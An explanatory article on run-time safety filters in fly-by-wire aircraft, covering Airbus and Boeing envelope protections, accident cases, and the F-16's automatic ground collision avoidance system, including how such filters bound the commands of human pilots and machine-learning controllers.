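# Run-time safety filters for human pilots and AI controllers in fly-by-wire aircraft

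## What a run-time safety filter does in an aircraft

A run-time safety filter is software that checks commands during flight before they reach an aircraft's flight controls. It passes commands that keep the aircraft within set limits and changes or replaces the rest. The commands come from the primary controller, which can be a pilot, an autopilot or a controller produced by machine learning. Engineers call the general approach run-time assurance (RTA), which means keeping a system safe by monitoring it and intervening during operation instead of relying only on checks made at design time. Airbus introduced a full set of such limits with its A320 airliner in 1988, according to the company's *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023). Since 2014, some U.S. Air Force F-16s have carried a filter that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, according to *Run Time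 Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022).

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a filter named Guardrails that they installed on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to test experimental flight software. For a test flight in September 2024, they set the filter to keep the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 g. As instructed, the pilot pulled the stick hard enough to command far more than 4 g. The filter passed on a command of no more than 4 g, so the aircraft pulled up less sharply than the pilot had asked. The onboard sensors recorded overshoots of a fraction of a g.

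### Load factor, angle of attack and the flight envelope

The filter in that test limited the load factor, which is lift divided by weight, measured in g. In straight and level flight it is 1 g. At 3 g the structure carries three times the aircraft's weight, and the pilot feels three times as heavy. Turns raise the load factor, as pull-ups do, because a banked wing has to produce extra lift to hold altitude. In a level turn the load factor is 1/cos φ, where φ is the bank angle, so it reaches 2 g at 60 degrees and 5.76 g at 80 degrees. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives these figures in its handbook chapter *Aerodynamics of Flight*, along with the limits for ordinary light airplanes, which are 3.8 g upward and 1.52 g downward.

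The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle up to a critical value, about 20 degrees for the wing that the FAA uses as its example. Beyond it the airflow breaks away from the wing and lift drops suddenly, which is a stall. A given wing always stalls at the same angle, but the speed at which it gets there varies with the load factor. Lift follows the equation

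L = C_L · ½ρV² · S

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C_L a coefficient that depends on the angle of attack. At the critical angle C_L has reached its maximum, so only more speed can produce more lift. A maneuver at n g needs n times the lift of level flight and therefore √n times the speed. An airplane that stalls at 50 knots in level flight stalls at 100 knots in a 4 g pull-up.

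Which limit the airplane reaches first therefore depends on its speed. At 80 knots the same airplane would stall at about 2.6 g, so a filter that only capped the load factor at 4 g would not prevent the stall. At 120 knots the wing could produce more than 5 g, and the cap would hold the load factor to 4 g. This is why engineers speak of a flight envelope, the range of speed, altitude, load factor and angle of attack within which an aircraft may safely fly. Outside it, the pilot may lose control or the structure may be damaged. Airbus also limits the pitch angle (how far the nose points up or down) and the bank angle on its fly-by-wire airliners.

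### From the stick to the control surfaces

In an older aircraft, a mechanical linkage connects the stick to the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick is connected to computers, which control the surfaces. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) describes how this works on Airbus airliners. The pilot moves a sidestick, and five to seven flight control computers interpret the movement as a request for a change of flight path. In normal operation, pulling or pushing the stick requests a load factor. The computers calculate how far each surface has to move and send electrical signals to the actuators, the hydraulic or electric devices that move it. Sensors measure how the aircraft responds, and the computers use those measurements to correct the surfaces. When the autopilot is flying, two other computers issue the requests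 instead of the sidestick, and the rest of the process stays the same.

Designers can put a filter at several points along this path. Airbus builds its protections into the flight control computers, where software adds what Traverse and colleagues call "protection orders" to the pilot's orders. On the X-62A, the filter came earlier in the path. The pilot's stick produced a pitch rate and a roll rate, and software converted the pitch rate into the equivalent load factor. Guardrails checked the load factor and roll rate, then passed them, changed or unchanged, to the aircraft's existing flight control software, which calculated the surface movements. This placement let Singletary and colleagues add their filter without redesigning the layers below it.

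Filters can also operate at more than one level. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design for an unmanned aircraft with four nested filters. The innermost keeps the aircraft stable. The second checks the commands that steer it toward its waypoints, the third checks that the waypoints are safe, and the outermost checks the assignment of mission tasks.

### The parts of a filter

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards body ASTM, describes a general design for a run-time safety filter. ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind, but the design also fits piloted ones. It has four parts: an input manager, a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch.

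Suppose an autopilot commands a descent, and the aircraft must not go below a certain altitude. The filter's input manager first establishes where the aircraft is and how it is moving. It discards or flags readings that cannot be right, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. It also compares independent measurements. If the altimeter shows a steady descent while another sensor shows a climb, at least one of them is wrong. Some filters put the autopilot's command through the same checks, so that the monitor can examine the command as well as the aircraft's motion.

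The safety monitor then compares the checked data with a trigger threshold. Designers set this threshold above the real limit because the aircraft keeps descending while the filter detects the problem, switches over and starts to pull up. While the aircraft is above the threshold, the switch connects the autopilot to the flight controls, and its commands pass through unchanged. Once the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor switches to the recovery function, which computes the recovery maneuver, in this case a pull-up to level flight. Only the monitor can set the switch, which connects one source at a time. When the aircraft is back above the threshold and the autopilot's commands are acceptable again, the monitor can reconnect the autopilot. The filter has failed if the maneuver cannot keep the aircraft above the real limit.

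The threshold must be far enough inside the limit to leave room to recover, but not so far that the filter intervenes when there is no real danger, which is called a nuisance activation. A badly designed filter can also switch rapidly between the two sources, a fault engineers call chattering.

A run-time safety filter works only in flight conditions for which the designers have both a monitor that can detect the danger and a recovery maneuver that can deal with it. Where either is missing, the designer has to develop it or keep the aircraft out of those conditions, according to *ASTM F3269*, an account of the standard's revision by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on it.

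### Three ways of intervening

The simplest filters limit the command. In the 4 g test the whole operation came down to one line of arithmetic,

u_act = min(4, max(0.2, u_des))

where u_des is the load factor that the pilot asked for and u_act the one that the filter passed on. A request for 6 g comes out as 4 g, and a request for 3 g comes out as 3 g. There is no separate recovery maneuver.

Limiting works here because the load factor follows the command after only a short lag. Altitude takes longer to respond, because a pull on the stick changes the load factor, then the pitch angle, and only then the altitude. An aircraft in a steep dive can still be above its minimum altitude when it is too late to avoid going below it. A filter that protects altitude, or keeps an aircraft out of a forbidden area, must therefore work out whether the aircraft can still recover, which the mathematics of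 "safe sets" defines exactly.

Some filters leave the primary controller alone until the last safe moment and then switch entirely to a recovery maneuver. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system, for example, switches to a maneuver that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

Other filters adjust the command continuously. Some compute the permitted command closest to the one requested. Others replace the switch with a mixer, which combines the request with the recovery command and gives the recovery command a larger share as the aircraft nears the limit. Continuous adjustment is smoother than a sudden change of control, which can wear out actuators and feels abrupt to the people on board.

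### One filter for humans and machines

All of these filters have the same outward form. Hobbs and colleagues define one as a function of two inputs, the aircraft's state x and the desired command u_des:

u_act = F(x, u_des)

The function must keep the aircraft within its limits and, subject to that, should keep u_act as close as possible to u_des. It does not depend on how the primary controller chose the command. If a pilot and a neural network both command 6 g in the same situation, the filter gives both 4 g.

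Human pilots and AI controllers need to express their commands in the same terms, so the X-62A's software first converted the pilot's pitch rate into a load factor. The argument for using the same filter for both also rests more on the form of the filter function than on flight experience, at least for Guardrails. Singletary and colleagues designed it for human and AI pilots, and the X-62A can fly under AI control, but a human flew in all of their tests. Human pilots also have needs of their own. According to Hobbs and colleagues, F-16 pilots came to trust the automatic pull-up partly because they could turn it off and because the maneuver resembled what they had learned in training.

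Aviation authorities normally accept flight software based on its design assurance, which is the evidence developers collect from requirements, reviews and tests. ASTM's standard calls anything without enough of this evidence "unassured". A non-binding appendix gives the example of a ground collision avoidance system for a piloted aircraft, in which the pilot is the "unassured function".

According to the appendix, a pilot's license provides some assurance of safety. But a licensed pilot may on rare occasions be disoriented or incapacitated, or fail to react to the approaching ground. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot flying over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell into a dive, and the automatic system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

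The standard also allows a human to serve as the recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning autopilot for small aircraft with two fallbacks, first an automatic recovery function and then the pilot, who can disconnect the autopilot or take hold of the controls. A person can therefore be either the safeguard or what the system guards against, depending on where the designer places them in the system.

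### Why AI controllers need a filter

Machine-learning controllers lack design assurance for a different reason. Regulators require any catastrophic combination of failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can demonstrate that by flying. When Traverse and colleagues wrote their paper, all of Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners had flown just over 40 million hours in total, about a twenty-fifth of a billion. Manufacturers therefore rely heavily on the development process. Airbus engineers use a formal graphic language to specify exactly what each flight control computer has to do. Tools translate much of that into code, and reviewers and testers check the code against the specification.

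Little in a neural network can be checked this way, because its behavior comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training, and no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "stay below 4 g". Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge some progress in proving networks safe, but they consider most learned controllers too complex for rigorous guarantees.

A reviewer can confirm the one-line load factor limit for every possible input. Filters that predict the aircraft's path are larger, and any proof about them depends on how well their model matches the real aircraft. Even so, Hobbs and colleagues argue that these filters are generally easier to verify than the controller, because a filter only has to keep the aircraft safe, not fly it well. Verifying the filter does not get harder as the controller becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat the work each time they retrain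 the network. Nagarajan and colleagues begin their history of the idea in 1998, when the computer scientist Lui Sha and three co-authors proposed the name "simplex architecture" for it. In 2001 Sha described it as using "simplicity to control complexity".

The filter has to meet the standard of evidence that the controller would otherwise have had to meet. The controller still needs to be well designed, because it can stay within all the filter's limits and fly to the wrong airport. ASTM advises against using a filter to make up for poor design, and Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller itself.

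## Limits built into the flight controls of airliners

Aircraft designers limited pilots' commands before fly-by-wire. The Airbus A300-600, an airliner with conventional controls, has a rudder travel limiter that reduces how far the rudder can move as the aircraft speeds up, because a large deflection at high speed could overload the tail. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, lists the limits as 30 degrees up to 165 knots, 9.3 degrees at 250 knots and 3.5 degrees from 395 knots.

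This cap on rudder travel failed in May 1997, when the crew of American Airlines flight 903 briefly lost control. The airspeed rose faster than the limiter could adjust, and the rudder spent about 20 seconds beyond its limit, twice exceeding it by about 8 degrees, according to FlightGlobal's *Investigation into 1997 American Airlines incident*. Investigators also found that pressing hard enough on the pedals could weaken the limit. Fly-by-wire removes this second problem because the pilot's force on the pedals no longer acts on the rudder, but the limiter must still adjust as fast as the airspeed changes.

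### Airbus protections in normal law

A control law is the set of rules by which flight control computers turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus calls the one in everyday use "normal law". Its main protections are hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed by pulling harder. The FAA described the A380's version in *Special Conditions* (2006), extra rules it wrote because its general rules did not cover such limits.

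The load factor limit is the simplest. The computers keep the pilot's command between −1 and 2.5 g, or between 0 and 2 g when the flaps and slats are out for takeoff or landing. Full back stick at cruising speed therefore produces 2.5 g. The structure has a 50 percent safety factor, so it can withstand about 3.8 g (Aviation Today, 1999). Below about 1.6 times the normal stall speed, the wing cannot produce 2.5 g, so the aircraft reaches the angle-of-attack limit first.

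That limit works differently. Once the angle of attack passes a threshold, α_prot, the stick stops requesting a load factor and requests an angle of attack instead. If s is the stick position, from 0 at neutral to 1 at full back, the request is roughly

α = α_prot + s · (α_max − α_prot)

where α_max lies below the stalling angle. A pilot who eases the stick fully back gets α_max, and one who lets go gets α_prot, according to the NTSB, which took its description from Airbus's manuals. A related function, alpha floor, increases engine thrust when the angle becomes high. At high altitude Airbus lowers the limit as the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) rises, because the airflow starts to shake the aircraft at smaller angles. The company sets α_max there at the point of mild shaking, as it explains in *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023).

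A pilot who holds the stick fully to one side can bank the A380 to at most 67 degrees. If the pilot releases the stick, the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees. A level turn at 67 degrees requires just over 2.5 g, so the bank limit nearly coincides with the load factor cap. The bank limit is lower when the wing has less lift in reserve. On the A320, it falls to 45 degrees once the angle-of-attack protection is active, according to FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide written for a flight simulator. In pitch, the A380's computers limit the nose to 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down.

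High-speed protection is looser and lets the pilot exceed the maximum operating speed, VMO. The manufacturer has shown that the aircraft has no structural or control problems up to a higher speed, the design dive speed, VD. If the pilot lets go of the stick above VMO, the computers raise the nose and bring the speed back towards VMO. If the pilot holds the stick fully forward, the aircraft exceeds VMO by a wide margin but does not reach VD. According to an Airbus training manual quoted in *High Speed Protection*, a pilots' forum thread, the pilot's ability to push the nose down fades to zero about 16 knots above VMO, but the aircraft may keep accelerating.

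Small excursions above the maximum speed are common. Airbus's *Management of Overspeed Events in Cruise* reports about one for every 1,400 flights, based on data from more than a million flights. They happened most often in cruise when the wind changed. The autopilot usually handles them. If the overspeed is large or prolonged enough to trigger the overspeed protection, the autopilot disconnects and the protection pulls the nose up.

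This protection also makes the aircraft lighter. Designers normally set VD by assuming that the aircraft drops into a path 7.5 degrees steeper and accelerates for 20 seconds. The A380's computers prevent the pilot from holding that dive, so the FAA accepted a smaller gap between cruising speed and VD. A lower VD reduces the design loads and allows a "significant weight saving", according to Airbus' *Tuning of High Speed Protections* (2023). Because the structure then depends partly on the software, the FAA set a maximum failure rate for the software.

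### Boeing's soft limits

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, has protections against stalling, overspeed and excessive bank, but the pilot can override all of them. In *Boeing B-777*, a chapter he wrote as a Boeing engineer, Bartley (2001) distinguishes "envelope limiting", which prevents the pilot from commanding more than a set amount, from "envelope protection", which only deters the pilot from doing so. Others call these hard and soft limits.

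The 777 discourages steep banks with a motor attached to its conventional control wheel. When the pilot rolls past a set bank angle, the motor pushes back, and turning the wheel further takes much more effort. The pilot can still bank more steeply by pushing harder than the motor.

In pitch, Boeing also uses trim. The 777's computers hold a reference speed that the pilot sets with switches on the wheel. When the aircraft flies slower than this, they lower the nose to regain speed unless the pilot keeps pulling on the column. Normally the pilot can remove this force by setting a lower reference speed. Near the stall this no longer works, because the pilot cannot set the reference speed below a fixed minimum, and the computers also make the column heavier. To stall a 777 in its normal mode, a pilot therefore has to keep pulling against a large force. The same scheme works in reverse above the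 maximum operating speed.

A soft limit leaves u_act equal to u_des, but it applies a force to the controls that is meant to make the pilot change u_des. It therefore works only on a primary controller that feels the force and responds by changing its command. An AI controller that sends its commands as numbers would be unaffected unless its designers made the force one of its inputs and trained it to respond.

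### The arguments for each design

Airbus mainly argues that a hard limit lets the pilot use more of the aircraft's performance. When a ground proximity warning sounds, a pilot without such a limit has to pull hard but stop short of the stall, with little time to judge where that point is. In *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023), Airbus tells crews to pull fully back in such an emergency, "without any limitation", and let the computers hold the angle of attack. The company also points to past accidents in which crews stalled aircraft despite stall warnings. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a report by the French investigation agency BEA, describes an Air France A321 that lost speed on its approach to Paris in July 2012 without the crew noticing. The protection came on, and the aircraft was not damaged.

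According to Bartley, Boeing chose this approach so that the 777 would behave like the aircraft on which its pilots had trained, and so that they could still leave the normal envelope, with the rising force as a warning. Some airline pilots objected to Airbus's load factor cap because in conventional airliners they could pull beyond the design limit in an extreme emergency, and they had come to count on that reserve for avoiding a collision or recovering from a dive. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 used it to recover from a near-vertical dive over the Pacific, reaching around twice the design load factor and landing with a damaged tail.

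According to the FAA, Airbus replied that its research had found that pilots rarely if ever used the extra capacity to avoid collisions, and that other protections would have prevented most or all of the dives in which pilots had exceeded the limit. This argument is reasonable when all of an aircraft's protections are working, but weaker when several have failed, because the load factor cap remains active after most of the others are lost.

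The accident at Bilbao on 7 February 2001 is stronger evidence against hard limits. An Iberia A320 was landing at night in gusty air when it met an updraft at about 200 feet, and the pilots lowered the nose. At about 50 feet a downdraft hit the aircraft, a sink-rate warning sounded and the crew called for full power to go around, according to FlightGlobal. Both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks, but the angle-of-attack protection reduced the nose-up command. The aircraft struck the runway at about 1,200 feet per minute, its nose gear collapsed, and the aircraft slid for about 1,000 meters. The investigators named the protection itself as the cause and said that a combination of gusts, windshear and stick movements "not considered in the design" had triggered it, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

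Airbus had changed this software two years earlier because the aircraft could come too close to a stall in heavy windshear, but the change made the protection trigger too easily. After Bilbao, the company modified the software again so that a rapid change in the angle of attack would no longer trigger the protection, according to *Iberia Flight 1456*, an encyclopedia article. A 777 pilot could have overridden a faulty trigger of this kind by pulling harder on the controls, but the Iberia pilots could not do so in the seconds they had.

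The landing of US Airways flight 1549 on the Hudson River in January 2009 can be used to argue for or against built-in limits. Geese had disabled both of the A320's engines, and all 155 people on board survived. The aircraft was slow enough for its angle-of-attack protection to be active over the last 150 feet, so the captain could pull fully back just above the water with no risk of stalling. But the aircraft touched down at an angle of 13 to 14 degrees, below its maximum of 17.5, according to the NTSB analysis quoted in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, another forum thread. A damping term in the software, meant to suppress slow oscillations in pitch, had weakened the captain's command. The FAA's later account, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, states that the protection "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose that slows the descent just before touchdown. Airbus's pilot training had not covered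 this effect, and the NTSB concluded that it should.

No software change can stop a frightened pilot from overriding a soft limit by mistake, because the resisting force must be light enough for a pilot to overcome in a real emergency. The limit also works only if the pilot notices and understands the force at a moment of surprise. The stalls that Airbus cites show that crews can miss or misread plain warnings, but they are imperfect evidence about the 777 because a heavy control column is harder to ignore than a sound.

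Accident statistics do not show whether hard or soft limits are safer. Airbus reports that accidents from loss of control in flight have fallen by 89 percent for the latest generation of airliners with envelope protection. Those aircraft also have better displays, sensors and warning systems, so the decline cannot be credited to the protections alone. The figure also does not separate hard limits from soft ones, since Airbus counts the 777 and 787 among the aircraft with such protection. SKYbrary's *SE040*, an industry safety plan for new aircraft designs, recommends protection against low speed and excessive bank "using hard or soft limits".

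Regulators have concentrated on making sure that hard limits are not too tight. For the A380, the FAA requires the load factor cap to allow at least 2.5 g and the bank limit to allow at least 65 degrees. For the A350, EASA, the European regulator, wanted pilots to be able to reach 0 g readily from level flight, or at least to change the flight path by 5 degrees per second. The FAA does not require a load factor cap. If a manufacturer sets one above the structural design limit, the FAA wants the stick to resist strongly and obviously at the design limit, which would combine a soft limit with a hard one above it.

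### How protections drop out

A hard limit that relies on wrong measurements can be worse than no limit. If wrong data indicate that the angle of attack is too high, the computers lower the nose of an aircraft that is flying normally, and the pilot cannot stop them by pulling back on the controls. This happened to a Lufthansa A321 in November 2014 after two of its angle-of-attack sensors froze, as described in Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411*. Designers therefore program the computers to turn off a protection when they detect that its data are unreliable.

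Bartley explains how the 777 handles conflicting sensor readings, using the example of its three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The computers use the middle reading. If the altimeters read 200, 210 and 500 feet, the computers use 210, and the faulty reading has no effect. If one altimeter has already failed and the other two read 200 and 500, the computers cannot tell which is right. They discard both, and the functions that need the height must work without it. The 777 compares its own calculations in the same way, running them on three flight computers with three processing channels each.

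Both manufacturers arrange the loss of protections in steps. The table combines Bartley's account of the 777 with FlyByWire's description of the A320.

| Mode | When it applies | Protections left |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus normal law | Everything working, or any single failure | All |
| Airbus alternate law | Certain double or triple failures | Load factor; some or all of the others go |
| Airbus direct law | Mainly loss of two or three inertial reference units | None |
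| 777 normal mode | Everything working, or failures that the spare units cover | All |
| 777 secondary mode | Larger failures, such as loss of all air data | None |
| 777 direct mode | Loss of all three flight computers or their data links, or the pilot's choice | None |

Airbus's steps follow from the measurements each protection needs. Accelerometers inside the aircraft measure load factor. Probes and vanes on the outside, which can ice up or jam, measure airspeed and angle of attack. An aircraft that loses its airspeed data can therefore lose its speed protection but keep its load factor cap. In direct law, the stick position sets the surface position without any measurement of the aircraft's response, so the protections cannot work. If all electrical power fails, A320 pilots can still use the rudder pedals and a trim wheel.

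Dropping a protection is also risky, because the pilot loses it when the aircraft is already in trouble. On Air France flight 447 in June 2009, inconsistent airspeed readings put an Airbus A330 into alternate law without stall protection, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Airbus therefore qualifies its advice to pull fully back by telling crews that, if a stall warning sounds, they must assume the protection may be gone and recover from the stall themselves.

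The A320 also drops all its protections except the load factor cap when its sensors are working but the aircraft is far outside the envelope, for example after violent turbulence. The thresholds include a bank of more than 125 degrees and a nose more than 50 degrees up or 30 degrees down, according to The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law*. Airbus designed the protections for an aircraft near its limits, and they could obstruct recovery when the aircraft is almost inverted.

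### What a cap can and cannot protect

A cap works well for the load factor, which follows the stick closely, and the structure's safety factor easily covers a small overshoot. The angle of attack is harder to control. A gust can raise it without any command, and a fast pull on the stick can carry the angle past the limit before the computers can stop it, so the software has to anticipate. According to an account of an accident at Teterboro, New Jersey, on the aviation website Code7700, the limiter on the Gulfstream GVII, a fly-by-wire business jet, comes on earlier when the pilot moves the stick quickly, and it begins with a nose-down command. The Bilbao software also reacted to how fast the angle was changing. Acting earlier reduces the overshoot but produces more nuisance activations, which can cause an accident close to the runway.

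Speed takes even longer to respond. The computers can stop the pilot from lowering the nose further, but an aircraft already descending steeply keeps accelerating until the nose comes up. The protection works because designers leave a gap between the maximum operating speed (VMO) and the design dive speed (VD) for the overshoot.

Capping the present command is not enough to keep an aircraft at a safe altitude. Suppose an airliner is descending towards flat ground at 290 knots, on a path 15 degrees below the horizontal. Its wings are level, its load factor is just under 1 g, and its pitch, speed and angle of attack are all within limits. Normal law does not intervene, and the aircraft can fly into the ground without exceeding any of its limits.

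Whether the pilot can still recover depends on the height that a pull-up would use. If the aircraft holds its speed V and pulls n times its weight in lift, starting from a descent angle γ, the height it loses before it is level is

h = (V²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At the 2.5 g cap this comes to about 170 feet, and at 1.5 g to about 490 feet. The aircraft is meanwhile descending at nearly 130 feet per second. At 300 feet, the pilot has about one second left in which to begin a full pull. At 100 feet, every load factor that the cap allows leads into the ground.

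Normal law helps with part of this problem, because a pilot who pulls fully back gets the strongest pull-up available without stalling, but the pilot still has to start it in time. Holding the 1 g command for one more second is harmless at 3,000 feet and fatal at 200, so the size of the command isn't enough to determine whether it is safe. To protect altitude, a filter has to keep recalculating its trigger threshold from h as the speed and descent angle change.

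## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter jets

Throughout a flight, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path the aircraft would take if a pull-up began at that moment and compares the path with a terrain map. As long as the pull-up would clear the ground, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

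Auto GCAS is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, which aviators call controlled flight into terrain. The pilot may be disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a hard turn. Between 1992 and 2004, 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s killed 24 people, according to Edwards Air Force Base's 2012 press release *Keeping the warfighter safe*. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 percent of F-16 losses, according to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, has put their share of F-16 losses at roughly half. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) attributes 25 percent of all Air Force fighter losses over forty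 years to these crashes, which is closer to Lockheed Martin's figure than to AFRL's.

The Air Force first tried six different warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, the program's manager, Amy Burns, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2016. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a busy one may miss it. Warnings also had to come early enough for pilots to react, when many were still flying low on purpose, so pilots learned to ignore the warnings or switched them off. Extra training did not help either. Griffin and colleagues, who worked on Auto GCAS at Lockheed Martin and AFRL, report that a pilot's flying experience made no difference to the accident rate.

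### From terrain map to pull-up

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of ground elevations. In flight, GPS and inertial sensors locate the aircraft on the map, and the software can look up the terrain several miles away in any direction. A prototype from the 1980s used a radar altimeter, which measures only the height above the ground directly below, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. Engineers replaced the altimeter with the map in 1992.

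The software scans the part of the map in the aircraft's path. In straight flight, the scanned area is a fan that widens ahead of the nose. The fan bends into a turn, and in a steep dive the area becomes an octagon because the aircraft could come out of the dive in any direction. The software divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which gives a simple profile of the ground ahead. This method is conservative because it treats a peak at the edge of a strip as if it were directly in the aircraft's way.

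At the same time, the software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery from its current flight condition, rolling to wings level and then pulling up at 5 g. It compares this path with the terrain profile. If the two touch at any point, the software requests the recovery and the autopilot flies it.

In simplified form, let z(t) be the aircraft's predicted height t seconds into a recovery that starts now, H(t) the height of the terrain profile at that point, and m a safety buffer. Then

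u_act = u_des, if z(t) − H(t) > m throughout the recovery
u_act = u_rec, otherwise

where u_rec is the command that flies the recovery maneuver. The test applies to the recovery path, and the path that the pilot is currently flying does not matter. A pilot can dive straight at the ground, and nothing happens while there is still room to pull up.

Hobbs and colleagues call this an implicit method. The safe set consists of the states from which the aircraft can stay within its limits indefinitely. It would be very hard to calculate in advance for a fighter over mountains, so the software simulates only the recovery from the present state. The simulation covers a limited time, so the recovery has to end in a safe condition, such as a climb away from the terrain. A longer simulation covers more of the flight ahead but is more sensitive to errors in the sensor data.

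The F-16's software tests only one maneuver, so it does not check whether an aircraft that cannot climb over a ridge might still be able to turn away from it. This matters little for a fighter, which has enough thrust to climb steeply. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version for civil aircraft, slower aircraft climb less well but can turn tightly, so their systems need at least three maneuvers: a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side. A filter with three maneuvers can wait to intervene until the last one still available is about to fail.

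Once the recovery begins, it continues until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. This prevents rapid switching between the pilot's commands and the recovery. The pilot can still end the maneuver at any time, or pull harder than 5 g to recover sooner. A separate function lets a disoriented pilot start the same recovery by hand.

The autopilot software that flies the recovery has to run on the F-16's redundant flight control computers, because a fault in it could crash the aircraft. The map and the prediction software can run on avionics computers that have no backup. Griffin and colleagues therefore put monitors in the flight control system that check the health of these components and determine whether a recovery would be safe. Auto GCAS uses no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out, and the pilot is the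 complicated and unpredictable part of the system.

### Why it waits until the last moment

Griffin and colleagues list three top-level requirements, in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not prevent pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

When two requirements conflict, the higher one overrides the lower, and preventing a crash, the system's main purpose, ranks last. If a recovery might endanger the aircraft or interfere with the mission, the system goes inactive, even though it then cannot prevent a crash. The FAA VAIL Project gives the reason for this order: pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected. An unexpected pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot who was in no danger.

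The system has to act later than an attentive pilot would, but early enough for the pull-up to work. The third requirement favors pulling up earlier, since extra height makes any recovery safer, but the second rules this out because fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground. In a strafing attack, for example, the pilot dives at a target and fires before pulling away.

A simple calculation shows how narrow this interval is. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees with its wings level, at a speed V of 200 meters per second (about 390 knots). In a pull-up at n g, one g offsets the aircraft's weight and the remaining n − 1 curve its path. The path is then roughly part of a circle with radius

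R = V² / (g(n − 1))

At 5 g the radius R of the pull-up is 40,000 / (9.81 × 4), or about 1,020 meters. The aircraft loses R(1 − cos 30°), about 137 meters, before it levels off. It also descends 100 meters every second, so if one second passes before the pull-up takes full effect, it loses a total of 237 meters. The recovery therefore has to begin at least 237 meters (about 780 feet) above the ground, 2.4 seconds before the aircraft would hit it.

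The calculation assumes flat ground, constant speed and a load factor that jumps to 5 g after exactly one second. It also treats gravity as acting directly against the lift throughout the pull-up. The more exact formula in the previous section drops the last assumption and gives 134 meters instead of 137. The delay matters far more, because the aircraft descends another 50 meters in each extra half second. An aircraft that starts upside down must first roll through 180 degrees, which takes longer than leveling the wings from a gentle bank.

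The same method gives very different heights for other dives:

| Speed | Dive angle | Height lost in pull-up | Height lost in 1 s delay | Lowest trigger height | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 10° | 15 m | 35 m | 50 m | 1.4 s |
| 200 m/s | 30° | 137 m | 100 m | 237 m | 2.4 s |
| 200 m/s | 60° | 510 m | 173 m | 683 m | 3.9 s |
| 300 m/s | 30° | 307 m | 150 m | 457 m | 3.0 s |
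| 300 m/s | 60° | 1,147 m | 260 m | 1,407 m | 5.4 s |

A fixed trigger altitude therefore would not work, and neither would a fixed time before impact, because the time needed ranges from 1.4 to 5.4 seconds.

To find out how late pilots would pull up, the developers had test pilots fly at the ground at many dive and bank angles. According to Burns, pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The figure makes more sense as the time left before it is too late to pull up, because in the 30-degree dive, an aircraft 1.5 seconds from impact is only 150 meters up and needs 237 meters to pull up safely. The developers set Auto GCAS to act 0.25 to 0.8 seconds before a pull-up would be too late.

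In the example, this margin adds 25 to 80 meters, so the system would take over between 262 and 317 meters. A pilot who leaves 1.5 seconds to spare would start pulling up at about 387 meters, so they would not trigger the system.

### Reducing nuisance activations

Activating late prevents most nuisance activations, but only if the prediction is accurate. A less accurate prediction requires a larger safety buffer, so the system intervenes while the pilot still has time to act.

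Before the Air Force put the system into service, its developers ran a flight test program that included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries and was completed in 2010. By late 2012, engineers had adjusted the predicted paths, recovery maneuvers, altitude buffers and cockpit displays to widen the protection and reduce nuisance activations. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied test pilots' trust in the system, use the term "nuisance budget" for the part of the design concerned with nuisance activations. The final design shows converging chevrons on the pilot's head-up display and sounds a warning just before it takes over.

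The developers turned the protection off in some situations. Hobbs and colleagues write that Auto GCAS must not activate during refueling or landing, at high angles of attack, at low speed, or when subsystems have failed. A landing pilot flies toward the ground and stops descending only at the last moment, which leaves no margin between normal flying and a dangerous approach. The F-16's system goes into standby when the landing gear comes down. Griffin and colleagues studied a version that would work with the gear down, concluded that it could easily cause nuisance recoveries, and proposed an automatic landing system instead.

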